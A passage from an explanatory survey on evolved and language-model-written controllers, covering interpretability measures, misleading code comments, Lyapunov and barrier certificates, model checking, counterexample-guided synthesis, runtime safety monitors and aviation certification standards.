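The programs beat the average human in two games and reached the maximum possible score in Pong. In Freeway, even the best score was below the human average. The competition entry claims that "with expert knowledge, the behavior of our agent could be fully explained". That would be a considerable advance on Wilson and colleagues' Atari programs, some of which were hard to interpret, but it is the developers' own claim about what experts could do.

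All of these results depend on the task having a short solution. Zhou and colleagues point out that every problem has a minimum complexity, and a model simpler than that can't perform well enough. A search for short programs can find a readable controller for a cart-pole because one exists. Nobody knows how many harder tasks have readable controllers. If driving a car through a city requires thousands of interacting rules, a program containing them would be hard to read whether it came from evolution, a programmer or a neural network.

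### Measuring interpretability

Size is the most common measure of readability because a computer can calculate it during the search. Weighting the operations improves the measure, but the weights are a matter of judgement. Hein and colleagues' weights give both tanh(v) and v·v + v a complexity of 5. A control engineer would recognise tanh(v) as a limiter at once, but might take much longer to see what v·v + v does to a cart.

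The weights can also come from people's answers. In 2020 Marco Virgolin and colleagues used 334 survey responses to build such a measure. Their questions asked people to work out a formula's output, or to say how the output would change as one input varied. From how accurate and confident the answers were, the researchers fitted this score:

interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2·ℓ − 0.5·n − 3.4·m − 4.5·k

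Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n is the number of operations, m is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and logarithms, and k is the number of times one of those operations is nested in another. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, while taking the formula's logarithm lowers it by at least 4.1. Under Hein and colleagues' weights, tanh counts only twice as much as "+ x", so these people found functions like logarithms harder, relative to addition, than those weights suggest.

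Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, note that user studies are expensive and that researchers have not agreed on a definition of an interpretable policy. Most do agree that interpretability is related to simulatability, meaning that a person can work out what the policy will do in a given situation. Kohler and colleagues therefore convert policies into simple programs and use automatic measures, such as size and the time needed to compute one action. Their conclusions are similar to those of earlier user studies.

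A stricter test is whether people can correct a faulty policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether experts can understand and modify compact decision trees, and reports edits that corrected misaligned behaviour in Atari games. However, these trees imitate neural networks and were not evolved, so they may not contain the odd code that evolution leaves behind.

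There appears to be no comparable published test in which people work with evolved controllers. Hein and colleagues report none, and their claim that industrial experts prefer short formulas rests on their own experience. The closest evidence is anecdotal, such as the researcher who improved at Kung-Fu Master by copying the evolved player's tactic. In a proper experiment, engineers would receive an evolved controller and a description of the plant, then predict what happens from several starting points. The experimenters would then introduce a fault and measure how long the engineers took to find and repair it. Giving another group a handwritten controller with similar performance would show whether the evolved one was harder to work with.

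### Names and comments from a language model

Code written by a language model usually has meaningful variable names and comments, which could make evolved code much easier to read than a tree of unlabelled operations. Guo and colleagues, for example, present their 59-line landing policy as code that people can directly inspect and modify.

But comments have no effect on a program's output, and neither do most variable names. They are like introns in this respect, because a false comment does not lower the score and selection cannot remove it. Names and comments can become false as the search changes the code around them. Consider a cart controller after several rounds of editing and numerical tuning:

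```
def policy(x, v):
    pull = -x - 1.8 * v       # move towards the target
    braking = -0.4 * v        # slow down before arrival
    return pull - braking
```

The result simplifies to −x − 1.4v, the best version of the cart controller from the first section. The program scores well, but both labels are misleading. All the braking comes from the line called "pull". The line called "braking" adds 0.4v to the force, which pushes the cart in the direction it is already moving. An engineer who wanted gentler arrivals might double the number in that line to −0.8. This would reduce the total damping from 1.4 to 1.0 and make the cart overshoot more.

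Systems that tune constants separately from the code, such as Bosio and colleagues' system, could easily produce this kind of mismatch, because tuning can change what a line does without changing its name.

Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that bad names are a problem. Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson (2017) gave nine developers six pieces of production code, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six, the original names gave no significant advantage over single letters, because they were poor or even misleading. People had written those names, so the study does not show how often a language model's names mislead, and no study seems to have examined this for evolved controllers.

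Software could easily record the value of "braking" during a simulation and report whether it ever pushed the cart the wrong way. A reviewer could also read a copy with neutral names before seeing the labelled version. A model could replace outdated comments by writing new ones for the finished program, but someone would still need to check them.

### Following, predicting and explaining

When researchers call a controller interpretable, they may mean that people can follow its steps, predict what it will do in a feedback loop, or explain why it works. A controller can have some of these properties without the others.

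The cart controllers −x − 1.4v and −100x − 14v are equally easy to follow, but only the first stays stable if the motor responds a tenth of a second late. This delay is a property of the motor, so it doesn't appear in either formula.

People can also predict a device's behaviour without being able to follow its steps. Thompson and Layzell could predict how the tone detector would respond to a pulse of a given length, and at what temperatures it would work, but they did not know how it stored the length. Such predictions are reliable only under conditions similar to those already tested.

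An explanation of why a controller works can show where it will stop working. The simplest mountain-car policy that Hein and colleagues found has a complexity of 1. It sets the force equal to the car's velocity:

force = v

The engine always pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. It adds energy at a rate equal to force times velocity, which here is v² and is never negative. So if friction is negligible, each swing takes the car higher until it clears the hill.

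The same explanation also shows that the policy fails if the car is standing still at the lowest point of the valley. Its velocity is zero, so the policy applies no force and the car stays there forever. Random starting positions would almost never include that exact point, so testing could easily miss the problem. An engineer who understands the policy can fix it by adding a small push whenever the car is stationary. With precise equations for the hill, the friction and the engine's limits, the energy argument could also be the basis of a formal proof.

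## Proving that an evolved controller is safe

A test shows what a controller does from one starting situation, while a proof can cover every situation in a range, including those nobody thought to try. For example, trying to prove that the mountain-car policy always gets the car out of the valley would expose the one starting point from which it fails. But a proof applies to equations that describe the machine, and only to a property that someone has stated precisely.

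### Why no checker handles every program

In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could tell, for every controller, whether its output ever exceeds 1. For any program P, we can write a controller that runs P silently and then outputs 2. Its output exceeds 1 exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

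A checker can still be useful if it sometimes returns "unknown", or if it accepts only programs in a restricted language. In genetic programming, the designer chooses the language anyway. A formula without loops always finishes. If it contains only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, a method that Alfred Tarski published in 1948 can decide any algebraic question about its output, although the computing time can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. Adding the sine function removes this guarantee, because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number, and no algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers.

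A controller whose code has no loops still runs in a feedback loop, because each action changes the next measurement. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that calculating exactly which states a system can reach is undecidable for sufficiently general plants that mix continuous motion with switching. Engineers can often avoid this calculation by finding a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the system is stable or stays out of unsafe states.

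### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, assigns a number V to every state of the system, much as energy does. If the target is x = 0, V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V′(x) < 0 for every other x

Here V′ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. An engineer can calculate it from the plant's equations without solving them. If the conditions hold near the target, a system that starts close enough returns to it. If they hold everywhere and V grows without limit as x does, the system returns from any starting point.

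Consider the plant x′ = x + u, which runs away from zero when nothing controls it. Suppose a search has evolved the law u = −2x − x³. Substituting it gives x′ = −x − x³. With V = x²/2, the rate of change is:

V′ = x·x′ = −x² − x⁴

This is negative everywhere except at zero, so the state returns to zero from any starting point.

Now suppose the actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 1. The formula calls for more than that once |x| exceeds about 0.45. For larger positive x, the actuator supplies only −1, so x′ = x − 1 and:

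V′ = −x·(1 − x)

For positive x, this is negative only when x < 1. The negative side is symmetric, so the proof covers |x| < 1. A state that starts at exactly 1 stays there, and one that starts at x₀ > 1 follows x = 1 + (x₀ − 1)·eᵗ. Starting from 1.01, the state reaches about 2.5 after five seconds and 221 after ten.

If every fitness case starts within |x| ≤ 0.9, all of them pass. From 0.9, the state takes 1.7 seconds to fall to 0.45 and then settles towards zero. More tests in the same range would never reveal the boundary at 1. A better controller wouldn't move that boundary, because beyond 1 even the strongest push leaves the state growing.

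A barrier function B proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. It must be zero or less at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe one, and it must never increase as the system moves. For the limited controller, suppose the permitted starts are |x| ≤ 0.9 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.95. The function B = x² − 0.81 satisfies the first two conditions. Its rate of change, 2x·x′, is negative for every |x| between 0 and 1, so |x| can never rise from 0.9 to 0.95.

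A barrier function does not prove that the system reaches its goal. A controller that held the state at 0.5 forever would satisfy the same conditions.

### Model checking as the fitness function

Some control programs have few enough states that a computer can examine them all. A model checker explores every possible sequence of steps and either confirms that a property always holds or returns a sequence that breaks it. In 2007 Colin Johnson used model checking to score candidate control programs for a vending machine against a list of required properties.

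*Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) applied the idea to mutual exclusion, in which two processes run the same code and share a resource that only one may use at a time. If each process has ten lines of code and they share three bits of memory, there are at most 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 combinations to check.

A plain yes or no makes a poor fitness score, because nearly all random programs fail and selection cannot tell them apart. Katz and Peled therefore graded each property on four levels:

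1. No run of the program satisfies it.
2. Some runs satisfy it.
3. The only runs that fail are those that pass up a chance to satisfy it infinitely often.
4. Every run satisfies it.

A program got credit for eventually letting a process in only if it also kept the two processes apart. The search started with 150 random programs and ran for up to 2,000 iterations. In each iteration, it picked five programs, produced 150 mutated variants and kept five from the combined group.

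One run produced an unfair program and then turned it into a correct one. Both have this form, in which each process has a flag (a shared bit) to show that it wants the resource:

```
raise my flag
while the other flag is up:
    while I have to give way:
        lower my flag
    raise my flag
(use the resource)
lower my flag
```

The programs differ in which process has to give way. In the earlier one, process 1 gives way whenever process 0 requests the resource, but process 0 never gives way, so process 1 may wait forever. In the later one, a third bit records which process used the resource last, and that process gives way. The later program resembles Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution from the 1960s.

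The improvement took two mutations. The first added a line that records the last user in the third bit. The line did nothing useful at first, and it slightly lowered the score because longer programs were penalised. The second mutation made the inner loop read that bit, so code that initially had no function was a step towards the correct program.

The final program is correct for two processes. Many algorithms have to work for any number of processes or any length of list, and model checking is undecidable for such families of programs. For these algorithms, Katz and Peled accept a program that passes exhaustive checks at many specific sizes, which they acknowledge is strong evidence but not a guarantee.

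### Counterexamples as new fitness cases

Most controllers read continuous measurements, so a checker cannot list their states. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver works with equations and inequalities instead. To prove that V always falls, an engineer uses the solver to search for a state in which V does not fall. If the solver proves that no such state exists, V falls throughout the range.

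For the limited controller above, no state between 0.1 and 0.9 has V′ ≥ 0. If the engineer extends the range to 1.1, the solver might return the counterexample x = 1.05, where V′ is about 0.05. That state can become a new fitness case.

*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the general loop, in which a generator proposes a program that works on the inputs collected so far and a verifier checks it against all possible inputs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, that input joins the collection and the generator tries again. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) includes genetic programming among its generators, where a program's fitness is the number of collected tests it passes.

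Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan built a genetic programming system around this loop in 2017. A solver checked candidates during the run, and the counterexamples it found became the tests that determined fitness. They reported that on standard program-writing problems, the system usually found correct programs faster and with fewer tests than the methods they compared it with.

Using a failed test to guide the search normally makes that test weaker evidence about the result, but it does no harm here because the evidence comes from the final check of all inputs. That check must be able to prove correctness. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that the loop can also run with a tool that finds counterexamples but cannot prove that none remain. Such a tool still improves the programs, but when it stops finding faults, the last program has passed more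 tests without being proved correct.

The loop can also reveal an impossible requirement. No controller with |u| ≤ 1 can recover from x = 1.05, so a search for one that does would continue until it ran out of time. Somebody would have to recognise that the specification was wrong.

### Evolving a controller together with its certificate

Finding V is often harder than checking it. Verdier and Mazo (2018), in *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming*, evolved the certificate and, in one experiment, the controller too. The designer specifies a safe region, a set of starting states and a goal region. V then has to satisfy three conditions, which combine a Lyapunov function with a barrier:

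- V ≤ 0 at every starting state
- V > 0 on the edge of the safe region
- V′ ≤ −γ wherever V ≤ 0 outside the goal, for some positive number γ

The system starts with V at or below zero, and V keeps falling until the system reaches the goal. The system therefore cannot reach the edge of the safe region, where V is positive. V also cannot fall forever, because it has a lowest value in the region, so the system must eventually enter the goal.

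Each candidate is first scored on how badly it breaks the conditions at a set of sample states, which starts with 100 states. In every generation, a numerical search tunes each candidate's constants. Only candidates that satisfy the conditions at all the samples go to the solver, dReal, and any counterexamples it finds are added to the samples. dReal can handle functions such as sines because it allows a small tolerance. It either proves that no state breaks a condition, or reports that some state breaks the condition or comes within the tolerance of doing so. Among equally good candidates, the search prefers those with fewer constants.

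One result balances a pendulum on a cart, where x is the angle from upright, v is the angular velocity and the control signal is limited to ±6:

u = −11.08x − 13.26v

V = −22.23 + 52.15x² + 13.10x·v + 17.39v²

A reader can check the first condition by hand. The starting angles and velocities lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and V reaches its maximum of about −1.6 when both equal 0.5 or both equal −0.5, so the condition holds. The researchers used a solver for the third condition because it has to account for the delay between one measurement and the next.

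The guarantee can be much weaker than the actual performance. V cannot fall below −22.23, and the experiments used γ = 0.1, so the proof guarantees only that the pendulum reaches the goal within 222 seconds, though it almost certainly arrives far sooner.

*Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (Verdier and Mazo, 2020) extended the method to plants that switch between modes. The table combines results from the two papers, with ten runs for each system.

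| System | State variables | What the search found | Successful runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant | 2 | V | 10 | 16 s |
| Polynomial plant | 2 | V | 10 | 48 s |
| Polynomial plant | 3 | V | 9 | 205 s |
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 | V and controller | 10 | 268 s |
| Voltage converter | 2 | V, which determines the switching | 3 | 35–50 min |
| Simplified wheeled vehicle | 3 | Controller and constants of V | 7 | 20 min |

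The times are averages, except those for the voltage converter, which are estimated from the number of generations. The populations had only 8 to 28 candidates, compared with 100,000 in Keane and colleagues' controller run. People also contributed a good deal. They supplied a short list of control actions to choose from in the first three rows, and part of V for the voltage converter.

The wheeled vehicle shows the value of searching over different structures. A 1983 theorem proves that no continuous control law can make this system settle at an exact point, which might discourage an engineer from trying one. But the specification required only that the vehicle reach a small region. Six of the successful runs found controllers with sudden switches, and one found a continuous polynomial.

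When a run fails, the researchers learn little, because the method isn't guaranteed to find a solution even if one exists. In the 2020 experiments, the solver exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate for a three-variable plant with periodic measurements. For a pendulum with periodic measurements, the search found no solution in 200 iterations. The 2018 method had solved both problems, so solutions existed.

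*Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) replaces the certificate with reachability analysis. The software calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in at each moment, then checks that set against the specification. In one test, a car with four state variables had to turn left within a second and finish in a small target region, despite disturbances. One search evolved the controller while another evolved disturbances to make it fail.

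In a published example, the first controller missed the target region from some starting points, and the software added one of them to the fitness cases. After three such refinements, the controller met the specification. Most of the ten runs needed about three refinements, but one needed 20. The calculated set is larger than the true one, so the method can reject a safe controller. The paper suggests favouring simpler controllers, partly because they may reduce this error.

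### Auditing policies from a language model

Guo and colleagues say that people can formally verify their 59-line Lunar Lander policy, but they report no proof. No one can prove that the policy always lands, because it failed some of its test landings. Narrower properties are easy to establish. For example, a reader can confirm from two lines of the published excerpt that the main engine fires whenever the craft is above a height of 0.6 and descending faster than 1.

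*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs on a larger scale. A language model wrote 174 programs for a simulated steel mill that rolls a hot slab to a required thickness in several passes. An automatic audit translated each program into constraints for Z3, another SMT solver, and proved that no program ever requests a negative reduction in thickness, a reduction that exceeds the mill's limit, or one that makes the slab too thin. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

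The proofs were quick partly because they concern a single action and not the long-term behaviour of the mill. The simulator also gives each program a list of permitted reductions, which excludes any that would exceed the limit or overshoot the target. The proofs rely on this list, so they would hold for any program that obeys it, but they do not cover the resulting forces. On 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, compared with four times for a simple handwritten controller.

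The best program also failed to finish five of 42 jobs outside the range used in the search. On one of them, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the remaining reduction was 3.400015 mm, just over the permitted maximum of 3.4 mm. The rule for the final pass therefore didn't apply, and another rule requested a pass of about 0.5 mm. The mill ignores passes below 1 mm, so the program repeated the request until the simulation ended. It still satisfied every safety property, because none of them required progress. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line rule that would have caught the fault.

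Keeping several programs and simulating each on a new job before choosing one reduced the problem. Four programs from the same search finished 41 of the 42 jobs, and four from another search finished all 42. This selection depends on the simulator, so it adds no proof of progress.

The audit software had errors of its own. It initially reported proofs for 63 programs that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. These included the best program, which in one situation outputs a reduction of 2.0 mm for a slab of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm for a slab of 7.05 mm. The translator had kept an old value for a variable when it could not calculate the new one. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the software, it proved the property for none of the 174 programs and checked it only with random tests, which also missed the fault in the best program.

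### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When a verifier rejects a controller, changing the last action before the failure may not help. For example, a car may already be going too fast to stop when it first gets close to an obstacle. Kresse and colleagues' software, ReachECO, works backwards from the failure until it finds a point where a different action would have kept the system safe. It then changes the controller only in the affected situations and repeats the verification.

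The controllers in their experiments were digital circuits trained with gradients, not evolved programs. Each divides the possible measurements into a very large number of cells and assigns one action to each cell. In an adaptive cruise control task with two state variables, ReachECO took an average of 19 seconds to repair each of the five controllers so that the car could never hit the vehicle ahead. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. Further training with an existing method took 47 seconds, but none of the resulting controllers avoided every collision in tests.

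Another controller drove a simulated car through 1,000 test runs without entering an unsafe state. If the runs were independent draws from normal use, this would suggest a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. Verification nevertheless found a possible violation after three time steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the violation was a rare but real failure or came from the verifier's overestimate of where the car could go.

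The same approach could work for evolved programs, since an added if-statement can change the action in one small region. But each repair makes the program longer, so a short formula would no longer be short after 39 repairs.

### Whether short programs are easier to verify

A short program usually gives the verifier fewer cases to consider than a neural network does. Many neural networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit doubles the number of possible cases if the verifier cannot tell in advance which applies. Forty such undecided units give about a trillion combinations, while a program with two if-statements has at most four paths. Good verifiers avoid examining most of the combinations, but the difference is still considerable.

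However, much of the difficulty comes from the plant. Even if the controller is a single line, a method that divides each state variable into 100 intervals has to check 10,000 boxes for two variables and a trillion for six. The largest system in Verdier and Mazo's table has three variables, and the turning car has four. Verifiers of neural controllers have gone further, and the problems in an annual competition for these tools include a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a small network over a few seconds of flight. Published results therefore do not show that evolved controllers allow proofs about larger plants than neural controllers do.

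The comparison isn't entirely fair to the evolved controllers. Verdier and Mazo's software had to find the certificate, and sometimes the controller too, whereas most neural verifiers check a finished controller. The certificates it finds also guarantee that the system reaches its target, without a fixed time limit, while reachability analysis often covers only a few seconds. Nobody seems to have run the same verifier on an evolved formula and a neural network that control the same plant equally well.

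Short programs can be very hard to analyse if they run repeatedly. For example, one simple rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Nobody has proved that repeating this rule leads to 1 from every starting number. A controller in a feedback loop also runs repeatedly, and features such as protected division can make its behaviour change abruptly.

Kresse and colleagues' results suggest that, for verification, the form of the controller matters more than whether people can read it. Their circuits are hard to read, but ReachECO verified and repaired them in about 2 seconds on the cruise control task when it had full information about which states were beyond recovery. A procedure that verified and retrained conventional neural networks took an average of 1,760 seconds, though the two procedures differ in more than the controller.

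For small plants, short formulas have a clearer advantage. A person can check some of the conditions on paper, as with the pendulum, instead of relying entirely on a solver. Verdier and Mazo also compare their controllers with those from tools that divide the state space into a grid. For the pendulum on a cart, one such tool produced a controller with 26,340 regions in 400 seconds. Verdier and Mazo's software, with the form of the controller fixed in advance, found a one-line controller in an average of 179 seconds.

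### Handing over to a trusted backup

An engineer can also use an unverified controller if a simpler one takes over in time. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a high-performance controller runs the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. If the state nears the edge of the region from which a trusted backup can recover, the monitor switches control to the backup. The safety proof then has to cover only the monitor, the backup and the plant.

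The plant x′ = x + u illustrates the timing. Suppose the backup is the limited controller from the worked example, which recovers from any |x| < 1, and the monitor checks the state every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the unverified controller pushes outwards with full force, so x′ = x + 1. From 0.9, the state would reach 1.10 before the next check, and the backup could not recover. From 0.8, it would reach only 0.989. The monitor must therefore hand over to the backup by about 0.8, even though the backup works almost up to 1.

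A monitor that only blocks actions leading directly to an unsafe state may act too late. If the unsafe states began at 2, such a monitor would allow the state to reach 1.5, and from there no action could stop it from growing.

This arrangement suits evolved controllers because it works even if nobody understands them. Thompson and Layzell suggested something similar for the evolved tone detector. It also has precedents in aircraft. The Boeing 777 has simpler flight control laws that take over if the normal ones are unavailable, and the F-16 fighter has an automatic system that briefly takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard, F3269, for using such monitors on aircraft with complex functions.

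Someone still has to design a backup controller and prove which states it can recover from. For a plant with many state variables, this may be as hard as verifying the evolved controller. A cautious estimate of those states makes the monitor intervene often, which removes much of the evolved controller's performance advantage. The monitor also relies on sensors, so a faulty reading can make it act too late.

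### Errors that a proof does not exclude

The equations may not match the real plant. If the plant in the worked example is actually x′ = 1.2x + u, the limited controller recovers only from |x| < 0.83, and x runs away from a start at 0.9, which the original proof covers. Designers can include such uncertainty in the proof by requiring V to fall for every plant within a range, but the calculation takes longer. For the pendulum on a cart, with the forms of V and the controller fixed in advance, Verdier and Mazo's software took 12 seconds on average with exact equations and continuous measurements. Adding a bounded disturbance raised this to 24 seconds, and measuring only every hundredth of a second raised it to 179.

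A specification can also require less than people assume. Verdier and Mazo's three conditions guarantee that the system reaches the goal region, but not that it stays there. In the first five experiments of their 2018 paper, they checked afterwards whether the system would also stay, and could prove it for only 19 of the 49 solutions. The other 30 may also keep the system there, but the certificates found for them did not prove it.

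Implementing the formula in a working device can introduce further errors. The Lyapunov proof for u = −2x − x³ assumes that the controller responds continuously. A digital controller measures the state, holds its output for h seconds and then measures again. Near zero, each step multiplies the state by 2 − eʰ. If h is more than about 1.1 seconds, this factor is below −1, and the state oscillates with growing amplitude instead of settling. Rounding can also cause failures, as it did when the steel mill stalled over 0.000015 mm.

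A proof may not hold even for a formula copied from the paper that reports it, if the paper rounds the numbers. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* prints its controllers with three significant figures, while the verified versions have six. The printed versions probably behave almost identically, but an engineer who installed one would need to verify it again.

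### What certification standards require

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sets the same objectives for code whether a person or a program wrote it. It has 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software. Developers have to start with written requirements, trace each part of the code to a requirement, and test the code against them. Genetic programming starts with a fitness score instead, so someone has to work out afterwards what each term in the evolved controller is for.

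The standard also requires developers to remove dead code, which would include the 25 unused nodes in Keane and colleagues' winning program. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Bosio and colleagues' ball-and-cup policy would not meet this requirement because two of its conditions are always true.

Under DO-178C, a tool needs formal qualification when it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output, so developers who fully verify an evolved formula do not have to qualify the evolutionary search that produced it. If they rely on the search to produce correct code, they have to qualify it as a tool that could introduce errors, which for Level A software takes about as much rigour as developing the flight software. Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, developers similarly assess whether a tool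 could introduce an error and how likely they are to detect it.

DO-333, a supplement to the aviation standard, allows formal proofs to replace some of the reviews and tests. Developers have to justify the method and its assumptions, and still need tests on the actual hardware. If they rely on a solver in place of other checks, the solver may need qualification too, because its proofs can be false, as some were in the steel-mill audit.

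IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. This would weigh against a controller that continued to evolve after installation. A formula that stops evolving before installation is ordinary code, so the developers can certify it in the usual way. If the formula is a one-line control law with a Lyapunov function, that function already provides much of the safety argument, but for a policy with dozens of thresholds, the developers would have to justify each one.
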